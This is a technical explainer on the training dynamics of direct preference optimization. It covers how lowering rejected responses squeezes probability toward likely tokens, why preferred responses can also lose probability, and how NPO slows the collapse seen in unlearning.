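# How training against rejected responses changes a language model's confidence

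## How preference tuning raises one response and lowers another

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training raises the probability of this preferred response relative to that of the other, rejected response. Developers usually run this stage after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and after a shorter round of training on example answers.

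The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning tends to give slightly better results, but DPO is still widely used because it is simple. Reports on two recent models, *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), describe a DPO stage.

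Half of a DPO update resembles ordinary training on good examples. The other half lowers the probability of the rejected response, which has side effects that ordinary training lacks. For example, it can also lower the probability of the preferred response. These side effects arise from the way a model computes probabilities.

### Scoring a response token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position a neural network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

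$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

All tokens' probabilities share a denominator, so one can't change without changing at least one other. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third logit rises from 0 to 1, the first token's probability falls to about 0.58, even though its own logit hasn't changed.

The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

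$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here π stands for the model's distribution over responses and θ for its parameters. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny even for a good answer because a sensible reply can be worded in a great many ways and each wording gets only a small share of the total. Researchers therefore use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a probability of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and a log-probability of about −100.

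In one training run in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025), the average log-probability of preferred responses rose from −130 to −90 during training on example answers. Random word sequences and scrambled versions of the preferred responses had log-probabilities between about −360 and −440. Each extra token adds a negative term to the sum, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality. Because the scale is logarithmic, a fall of 10 makes a response about 22,000 times less likely.

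Researchers can compute such a score without having the model generate the response. They give the model the prompt and the full response, then record the probability it assigns to each token of the response. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model conditions on the supplied tokens even where it would have written something else, and a mask stops it from using later tokens to predict earlier ones.

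### Confidence, calibration and stated certainty

Ren and Sutherland use "confidence" for the log-probability that a model assigns to a given response, which is the meaning relevant to preference tuning. Calibration is different because it compares probabilities with outcomes. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the usual definition, that a model answering with confidence *p* should be right with a probability of about *p*. It illustrates the difference with a coin biased towards heads. A model that must predict the next toss does best by always answering "heads", which means giving that answer all its probability, but that probability is then a poor estimate of how often the coin lands heads.

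A language model also assigns a log-probability to each exact wording. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" are separate strings, as Wagner and Abend point out, and the probability of their shared meaning is spread over both. When training makes one response less likely, it may therefore make a paraphrase more likely.

A model can also state its confidence in words, a third measure that may not match the token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer. The average token score (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities) was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A confidence score therefore depends on the context as well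 as the response, so comparisons before and after training are meaningful only if the prompt stays the same.

Two other quantities describe whole distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log *p* over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The three-token example above has an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 when all three tokens are equally likely, and a distribution with everything on one token has an entropy of zero. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution *P* lies from another, *Q*:

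$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are identical. Preference tuning usually uses it as a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

### Upward and downward pushes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training on example answers that normally precedes preference tuning. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the example response under teacher forcing, so it has a term for raising a response but none for lowering one. Suppose the example's next token has probability *p*. A gradient step raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p* and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. Both changes shrink toward zero as *p* approaches one.

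Models were trained to avoid unwanted text before DPO. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) added a loss term, −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to an unwanted token, mainly a repetition. The term shrinks as *p* falls. The gradient that lowers the token's logit is proportional to *p*, so it is small once the token is already unlikely. With beam search, a decoding method that looks for high-probability continuations, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 0.523 to 0.013, close to the 0.006 of human text.

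A more direct approach is to reverse the supervised update so that it lowers the log-probability of a response. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this a negative gradient in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, and sort training methods by whether they contain one. DPO does, as do the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and REINFORCE. These two algorithms score the model's own samples and lower the probability of those with negative normalised reward, which roughly means those that are worse than average. Methods that only imitate preferred responses, or the best of several samples, have no negative gradient.

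The reversed supervised update still pushes down an already unlikely token's logit at almost full strength, while the push from the unlikelihood term fades as the token's probability falls. For a token with probability 0.001, the reversed update's push is proportional to 0.999 and the unlikelihood term's to 0.001.

### Where the pairs come from

Each example in a preference dataset has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts). Off-policy responses come from elsewhere, such as other models or a fixed public dataset. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning, on-policy data must come from the model in its current state, while writers on preference tuning often extend the term to samples from the checkpoint just before the preference stage. Those samples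 can become less typical of the model as training changes it.

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO with pairs sampled from the SFT model, but expected practitioners to reuse existing datasets, as many do. For both Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These pairs were off-policy, meaning that neither response came from the model being trained. *Olmo 3* argues that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. A model's own samples tend to be likely under that model, whereas Ren and Sutherland expect both responses in an off-policy pair to be less likely. Training then often lowers the probability of a response that the model would rarely have written anyway.

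### The DPO loss and its gradient

Before DPO, the standard procedure was to fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to increase the reward while a KL penalty kept the language model close to a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model, usually taken after SFT, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model can drop out. For any reward *r*, the best solution to the penalised problem has a known form:

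$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to one and is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a judge picks one response over another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) maps any number to a value between zero and one. Since *Z*(*x*) is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels in the difference. Writing *y*⁺ for the preferred and *y*⁻ for the rejected response, the loss is

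$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where 𝔼 denotes the average over the dataset. A shorter form helps. Let the margin *m* be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let *m*ref be the same difference under the reference model. The loss for one pair is then −log σ(β(*m* − *m*ref)), and it falls whenever the margin grows. Its gradient is

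$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, w \left(g^+ - g^-\right)\right], \qquad w = \sigma\!\left(-\beta (m - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

Here *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, so the first term raises the probability of the preferred response, just as SFT would, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The same weight, *w*, multiplies both terms. At the start, the trained model and the reference are identical, so *w* is 0.5. With β at 0.1, *w* falls to about 0.20 once the margin has grown by 14, and to 0.007 once it has grown by 50. If the margin has instead shrunk by 14, *w* rises to 0.80. Pairs that the model orders wrongly relative to the reference therefore get larger updates than pairs it already separates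 well. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important in practice, since without it the model's text could degenerate.

However, the weight never reaches zero, and it depends only on the margin, not on how unlikely the rejected response has already become. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, *w* doesn't change, and training keeps pushing the rejected response down as strongly as before.

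### A better margin with two less likely responses

An invented example shows what the loss does not determine. Two responses to the same prompt are each 100 tokens long and start with a log-probability of −100, and β is again 0.1.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One possible result | −93 | −107 | 14 | 0.22 |
| Another possible result | −112 | −126 | 14 | 0.22 |

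The first row shows what most people would expect "preference tuning" to do. In the second row, the margin also improves by 14, but the preferred response becomes about 160,000 times less likely and the rejected one about 200 billion times less likely. The change per token is milder. Over 100 tokens, the typical token probability falls from 0.37 to 0.33 in the preferred response and to 0.28 in the rejected one. The loss is identical in both rows because adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves the margin unchanged. The cancellation of *Z*(*x*) reduces the compute DPO needs, but it also removes any direct constraint on the absolute level of the log-probabilities. In the idealised problem, the requirement that all probabilities sum to one would fix that level, but a dataset with two responses per prompt provides no information about the other possible responses.

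Lambert writes that both probabilities often decrease in DPO training, as in the second row, with the rejected one falling further, and that the practical effect is not well understood. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability while the preference loss improves. Ren and Sutherland attribute much of the general decline to the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely output moves probability to the output that was already most likely. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability that the pair and its near neighbours lose must go to other responses, and the DPO loss has no term that determines which ones.

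## What one downward step does to a softmax distribution

The DPO loss doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that a rejected response loses. The softmax function partly determines this, even when a model predicts a single token. Ren and Sutherland analyzed its effect in multiclass logistic regression, which is equivalent to the last layer of a language model on its own. They keep the feature vector φ, the list of numbers that this layer receives, fixed and train only the weights that convert φ into logits. Their analysis has no preferred response, and each step only lowers the log-probability of one token, *y*.

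### How the logits move

The log-probability of *y* is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. It rises at the rate 1 − *p*ᵧ when the logit of *y* increases, and falls at the rate *p*ᵢ when the logit of another token *i* increases. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of *y* moves every logit in proportion to these rates:

$$z_i' = z_i + s\,p_i \quad (i \neq y), \qquad z_y' = z_y - s\,(1 - p_y)$$

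The step size *s* is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of φ. The changes add up to zero, so the other logits together rise by exactly as much as the logit of *y* falls. The largest part of that rise goes to whichever of the other tokens was most likely before the step.

In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Ren (2025) gives an intuitive reason. A token's probability falls if its own logit falls or if the softmax denominator grows. The exponential function is steepest at high values, so raising the largest logit is the most effective way to increase the denominator.

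The new probabilities follow directly. If Δᵢ is the change in the logit of token *i*, then

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} = \frac{e^{\Delta_i}}{G}, \qquad G = \sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta_j}$$

Here *G* is the average growth factor of all the tokens, weighted by their old probabilities. A token gains probability only if its own factor is above this average, so its logit can rise while its probability falls.

### A five-token example

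Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, and *s* is 1. The table gives their probabilities before and after one downward step against either the least likely token or the most likely one. Both steps start from the same distribution.

| Token | Before | After a step against E | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.804 | 0.597 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
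| D | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.02 |

The step against E changes the five logits by +0.70, +0.20, +0.07, +0.02 and −0.99, and the average growth factor is 1.75. The factor for A is *e*^0.70, or 2.01, which is above the average, so A's probability rises. The factor for B is 1.22, which is below the average, so B loses almost a third of its probability even though its logit went up. C and D lose even larger shares of theirs.

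A gains 0.104 in total. Only 0.008 of that comes from E, which started at 0.01. The other 0.096 comes from B, C and D, which the step didn't target. This step is large, but the imbalance doesn't depend on its size. With *s* at 0.1, A gains 0.012 and E loses 0.0014.

The step against A lowers A's logit by 0.30 and raises the others by between 0.01 and 0.20. The average growth factor is 0.87, so every token except A gains probability, as most people would expect.

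Entropy therefore falls in one case and rises in the other. (A nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms.) Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, start from the same logit update and derive an estimate that holds for small steps. For a downward step it is

$$\Delta H \approx s\left[\,p_y\,(H + \log p_y) - \sum_j p_j^2\,(H + \log p_j)\right]$$

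where *H* is the entropy before the step. The sum over all tokens is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the estimate. The first term depends on the target, and it is negative whenever the target's probability is below *e*⁻ᴴ, which is 0.41 in the example. A small downward step against B, C, D or E thus always reduces entropy. Only A is likely enough for the first term to outweigh the sum. The formula predicts a change of −0.26 for the step against E and +0.15 for the step against A, compared with actual changes of −0.23 and +0.13.

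### Two guarantees and three trends

Ren and Sutherland prove that, for any starting distribution and any step size, the token being pushed down loses probability and the most likely other token gains probability. Both results follow from the growth factors. The token being pushed down is the only one whose logit falls, so its factor is the smallest and must be below the average. The most likely other token has the largest factor, which must be above the average.

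What happens to the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. For a small step, token *i* gains probability if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The sum of squared probabilities measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals 1/*V* for a flat distribution over *V* tokens and approaches 1 when a single token has nearly all the probability. In the example it is 0.535. A token must therefore have a probability above 0.525 to gain from a step against E, and only A does. For a step against A the threshold is −0.165, so every other token gains.

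Ren and Sutherland also describe three trends, which they don't present as guarantees. One is that likely tokens tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, because the growth factor increases with the token's probability.

Squeezing is also stronger when the distribution is peaked. A peaked distribution has a larger sum of squared probabilities, so fewer tokens exceed the threshold. If one token other than the target holds most of the probability, every other token loses probability. Language models often produce peaked distributions, since only a few tokens are reasonable continuations at a given point.

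The last trend is that the effect is stronger when the rejected token is less likely. The threshold subtracts the rejected token's probability, so it stays high when that token is unlikely. Ren and Sutherland write that the other tokens then lose more and the top token gains more. Their argument concerns the losses, and the claim about the top token doesn't always hold. In the example, a step against B raises A to 0.878, while a step against E raises it only to 0.804. Most of A's gain from the step against B comes from B itself. C and D end slightly lower after the step against E, consistent with the trend.

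A step against a target with almost no probability to lose still has nearly the full effect. If the example had a sixth token with a probability of one in a million, a step against it would raise A to about 0.80.

### The logistic regression test

Ren and Sutherland checked this reasoning on a small logistic regression with 50 classes and five features. They used random weights and features and a learning rate of 0.5, and compared the predictions before and after a single step.

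An upward step on class 21 raised that class and lowered all the others. The experiment then reversed the sign of the learning rate in three cases, using two starting distributions. In the flat case, every class had a probability of about 0.02, and a step against class 42 spread the lost probability evenly over the other 49. This agrees with the threshold above, which is zero for a flat distribution.

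In the peak case, classes 5 to 11 had relatively high probabilities, and the step was against class 11, the most likely. The probability it lost went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, while the unlikely classes hardly changed. The valley case used the same distribution, but the step was against class 42, which had a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵. Class 11 then rose sharply and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10.

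They use the peak case to model on-policy training, where the model would plausibly have written the rejected response itself, and the valley case to model off-policy training. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes. They suggest the feature vector may have been longer in that run, which would make *s* larger at the same learning rate. A typical language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, so they expect the effect to matter even at small learning rates.

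Two papers from 2026 have since reproduced the result. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) repeated all the cases with 50 and 1,000 classes and also found extreme squeezing in the valley case. However, it reports that the update "effectively freezes", with a change of only about 3 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the top class rose sharply in the original. The starting point may explain the difference. If one class already has almost all the probability, the others have very little probability to lose, however far the logits move. The reproduction therefore supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

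Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, used a model with three classes and 1,000 dimensions. They trained it on class 0 for ten epochs, to imitate SFT, and then lowered the probability of class 1. The probability of class 0 rose, while that of class 2 fell along with class 1, although neither stage of training had targeted class 2. The peak at class 0 came from the earlier supervised training, much as it would in a language model that goes through SFT before DPO.

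### Why the downward step does not stop by itself

Each SFT step raises the target's logit by less as the target's probability approaches 1. At a probability of 0.99, the logit rises by only 0.01*s*.

A downward step lowers the target's logit by more as the target becomes less likely. The logit falls by 0.5*s* when the target has a probability of 0.5, and by 0.99*s* when that probability is 0.01. Plain gradient ascent, which repeats this step to increase the supervised loss, never reaches an end point, because a log-probability can fall without limit. After five steps against E in the example, A has a probability of 0.99 and E about one in a million. Each further step widens the gap between the logits of A and E by about 2, which makes E roughly seven times less likely.

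Luo and colleagues describe the asymmetry more formally. They follow the residual, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and a distribution that puts everything on the target. Its size determines how far the logits move. They split the residual into components along the directions of curvature of the loss, where curvature means how quickly the gradient changes. For a small step, each component *e*ₖ changes as

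$$e_k' \approx (1 - \eta\,\mu\,\lambda_k)\,e_k$$

where η is the learning rate, μ the squared length of the feature vector and λₖ the curvature in that direction. An upward step has a positive η, so the factor is below one and the residual shrinks. A downward step has a negative η, so the residual grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is greatest. Luo and colleagues consider this growth to be the source of the squeezing effect.

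The growth levels off as the distribution concentrates on one token other than the target. The curvature approaches zero, and the residual approaches its maximum length, √2. From then on, the logits keep moving at a constant speed.

The strength of a downward push depends on the loss. If training lowers the target's probability instead of its log-probability, every logit change gains an extra factor of *p*ᵧ, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives for reinforcement learning. The push then weakens as the target becomes unlikely, as it does with the unlikelihood loss.

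### Braking the push

Unlike plain gradient ascent, DPO takes smaller steps as the margin grows, because the weight *w* in its gradient falls and the effective step size *s* falls in proportion. With β at 0.1, a step taken after the margin has grown by 50 is about 1/75 the size of a step at the start.

However, DPO's weight depends only on the margin, so it doesn't shrink when both responses become less likely at the same rate, even if the rejected response is already very unlikely. DPO also multiplies the push on every token in a rejected response by the same weight, though the response may contain many ordinary tokens and a few very unlikely ones.

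A related method shrinks its downward steps according to the rejected response alone. It comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. The simplest approach is gradient ascent on the loss for those examples, which consists entirely of downward steps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which forgetting improves briefly and then gets worse, while the model's general ability drops to zero and its output turns into gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the steps staying the same size even on examples the model has already forgotten.

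Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss with the preferred response left out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is that of plain ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

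NPO's weight is 1 at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.40 once the response's log-probability has fallen by 14, and 0.013 once it has fallen by 50. Beyond that, each further fall of about 7 halves the weight, so the next fall of the same size takes about twice as many steps. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

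Zhang and colleagues analyzed logistic regression with two classes, assuming that the examples to forget overlap little with each other. They proved that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO also keeps moving the model away, but the movement slows enough that training can end before the damage is serious.

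They then tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. The researchers first trained a Llama-2-7B-chat model on all the authors, then trained it to forget some of them. They compared it with a model that had never been trained on those authors, and counted the forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two (a p-value above 0.05).

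When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, only NPO-based methods passed the test. At 10%, the only method that passed while largely preserving general ability was NPO combined with supervised training on the authors to be kept. With tuned weights, this combination also passed at 50% and 90%.

The brake explains only part of these results. Giving the supervised part more weight, up to a point, improved both forgetting and the model's general ability. But gradient ascent, which lacks the brake, still collapsed with the same supervised part, so upward training alone was not enough to prevent collapse.

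Lowering a response's probability more slowly can still move probability to unwanted responses. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient ascent and NPO to Llama 3.2 1B to make it forget 10% of TOFU. In one example, the model answered with the word "always" over and over after gradient ascent. NPO kept the text fluent, but the model could still reveal the same fact in other words. When asked which language one of the invented authors writes in, the model had originally answered with a full sentence about English and a global audience. NPO lowered that sentence's probability from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered "She mainly writes in English."

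Li and colleagues also use the term "squeezing effect", more loosely, to describe probability moving from the target to likely paraphrases of it. The softmax derivation predicts that the most likely alternative token gains probability, but it doesn't imply that the alternative has the same meaning. They attribute the similarity in meaning to what the model learned in pretraining.

### What a single prediction leaves out

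The derivation omits the upward push on the preferred response, and including it can change the result completely. Suppose the preferred and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, after the same text, and both pushes have strength *s*. The upward push lowers every logit in proportion to its token's probability, and the downward push raises each logit by the amount the upward push lowers it, so these changes cancel. This leaves the preferred token's logit *s* higher, the rejected token's *s* lower, and the others unchanged.

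If B is the preferred token and E the rejected one in the five-token example, a paired update raises B from 0.20 to 0.41 and lowers E to 0.003. A gained probability when only the downward step was applied, but now it falls from 0.70 to 0.52. A, C and D are all multiplied by the same factor, 0.75, so there is no squeezing. Ren reaches the same conclusion for paired updates and notes that it contradicts what happens in real DPO training.

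Ren's proposed explanation is that responses are sequences. If the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the model predicts "think" and "don't" after the same text, and the pushes there cancel as above. After that, the preceding text differs between the two responses, so the push on each later token has no exact counterpart from the other response. The cancellation weakens as the responses diverge, and squeezing can build up over the remaining tokens.

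In a sequence, squeezing also favours the most likely token at each position separately. Ren and Sutherland note that these tokens don't necessarily form a preferred response. They may not even form a sensible sentence, because the model predicts each one from the supplied text, not from the other top tokens. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the summed log-probability of the top tokens rose while that of every other response they tracked fell.

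A network uses the same weights in every context, so a downward step after one piece of text also changes its predictions after others. If only the final layer learns, the logits in a second context change by the same pattern as in the first, scaled by a factor that depends on how closely the two contexts' feature vectors align. A token that was most likely in the first context therefore gets a boost in similar contexts, whether or not it fits there. In a full language model, training also changes the feature vectors, so this rule is only an approximation.

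To test how pushes accumulate across contexts, Ren trained a model with a 16-token vocabulary and fixed random features to predict each token from the one before it. Training on random sequences with upward pushes alone made the predictions flatter, because each push favoured a different token. When Ren added downward pushes of equal strength on a second set of random sequences, the predictions became more peaked. The thesis summarizes this as "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". Downward pushes on many different tokens all tend to raise the same few likely ones.

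The experiment is good evidence that paired upward and downward pushes can sharpen a distribution, but weaker evidence that squeezing is the reason. The tokens in both sets were random, so in any given context the pushes would roughly cancel on average. Chance differences between the sets would still raise some logits and lower others, which alone would make the predictions more peaked. The responses in real preference pairs aren't random in this way. They often share words and phrases, and how much the pushes on them cancel depends on how similar the network's features are for each response.

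## Why the preferred response can lose probability too

Every DPO step includes an effect that raises the preferred response's probability, so that probability can fall only if something else outweighs this effect. Razin and colleagues measure this fall, which they call likelihood displacement, by the change in the preferred responses' average log-probability over the dataset. The change can also be measured for a single pair. Because the dataset measure is an average, it can show displacement even when some preferred responses became more likely.

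Displacement is called benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, it is benign when a refusal loses probability to a differently worded refusal, but catastrophic when the refusal loses probability to a harmful answer.

### A loss that fixes only a difference

Displacement can also occur with losses other than DPO. Razin and colleagues analyze a family of losses that depend on the two responses only through the margin. The family includes identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a margin of a fixed size, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin.

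Such losses constrain only the gap between the two log-probabilities. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this under-specification. As the gap widens, both responses may become less likely, as in the earlier example, or both may become more likely.

For Yuan and colleagues, a rise in the rejected response's probability is a concern mainly in safety training, which aims to make certain responses rare. A fall in the preferred response's probability matters more when the model should learn to produce that response, such as a human-written solution to a mathematics problem or the output of a stronger model. If both responses are samples from a model that is still in training, it is less clear how either probability should change.

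Under-specification explains why the preferred response can lose probability, but not why this happens so often. Many outcomes have the same loss, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting model and on how the parameters link the two responses.

### A model that already fits the preferred responses

One explanation looks only at the starting model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q∗*, argue that preferred responses should become less likely on average if the reference model already matches the preferred data. As Tajwar and colleagues restate the condition, the reference model's distribution must exactly equal the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset. The average change in log-probability is then

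$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

Any change to the model's distribution therefore lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and each makes up half of the preferred responses. If training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, one log-probability rises by 0.18 and the other falls by 0.22, so the average falls by 0.02.

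SFT maximises the average log-probability of its examples, so if those examples were the preferred responses and training reached the maximum, later training can only lower that average. This fits the observation by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, confirmed by Ren and Sutherland, that the decline is worse when SFT runs longer before DPO.

Tajwar and colleagues reply that the condition doesn't hold in typical training. Developers usually sample both responses from the reference model and prefer the better one, so the distribution of preferred responses differs from the model's own. Even after SFT on the preferred responses alone, a network may not reproduce their distribution exactly.

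However, Tajwar and colleagues agree that the preferred response often loses probability anyway. They attribute this to factors including the amount of data, the model's capacity and the similarity of the two responses. Razin and colleagues also found the same drop in models that had skipped SFT. Preferred responses can therefore lose probability even when the model doesn't already fit them closely, though a close fit does leave little room for their average probability to rise.

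### When the two gradients overlap

Yuan and colleagues explain the fall through the parameters that both responses share. As before, *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by *C*(*g*⁺ − *g*⁻), where *C* is the learning rate multiplied by β and by the DPO weight *w*. For a small step, the log-probabilities change by

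$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

The squared norm ‖*g*⁺‖² measures how strongly the upward push affects the preferred response. The inner product ⟨*g*⁺, *g*⁻⟩ measures how strongly each push affects the other response. It is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

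The preferred response loses probability when the inner product exceeds its own squared norm. The table gives invented examples, with *C* set to 1.

| Squared norm, preferred | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | −3 | +7 | −12 | +19 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | +4 | −9 | +13 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
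| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

When *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ have squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 4, so the margin grows by 3. Swapping the norms makes both responses more likely. The margin grows in every row because its change is *C* times the squared length of *g*⁺ − *g*⁻, which can't be negative.

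The inner product of two gradients can't exceed the product of their norms, so a small step on one pair can lower the preferred response's probability only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. With norms of 2 and 3, as in the first four rows, that probability falls when the angle between the gradients is below about 48 degrees. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer in practice. Earlier SFT probably contributes, because a response's gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict its tokens. Length could also contribute, since each extra token adds a term to the gradient.

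The inner product also determines whether pushing the rejected response down raises or lowers the preferred response's probability. When the inner product is negative, as in the first row, the push raises that probability. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for losses of this kind, if the average inner product is never positive during training, the preferred responses end up at least as likely with the downward push as without it.

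Yuan and colleagues analyzed simplified settings and found that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens. It can be large and positive for whole responses even when the inner products for individual tokens are small or negative.

### The imbalance between the two derivatives

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, also trace DPO's problems to the interaction between the two gradients, but they focus on an imbalance in size. Their title refers to a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, a degradation of learning into suppressing that response, and a dispersion effect on responses outside the dataset. The imbalance appears when the DPO loss is differentiated with respect to the two probabilities themselves:

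$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)} = -\frac{\beta w}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\beta w}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}$$

The derivative for the rejected response is larger than the one for the preferred response by a factor of π(*y*⁺)/π(*y*⁻). If the preferred response has a log-probability of −112 and the rejected one −126, that factor is about 1.2 million. The factor grows as the rejected response becomes less likely. The weight *w* also shrinks, but with β at 0.1 it does so too slowly to stop the rejected response's derivative from growing.

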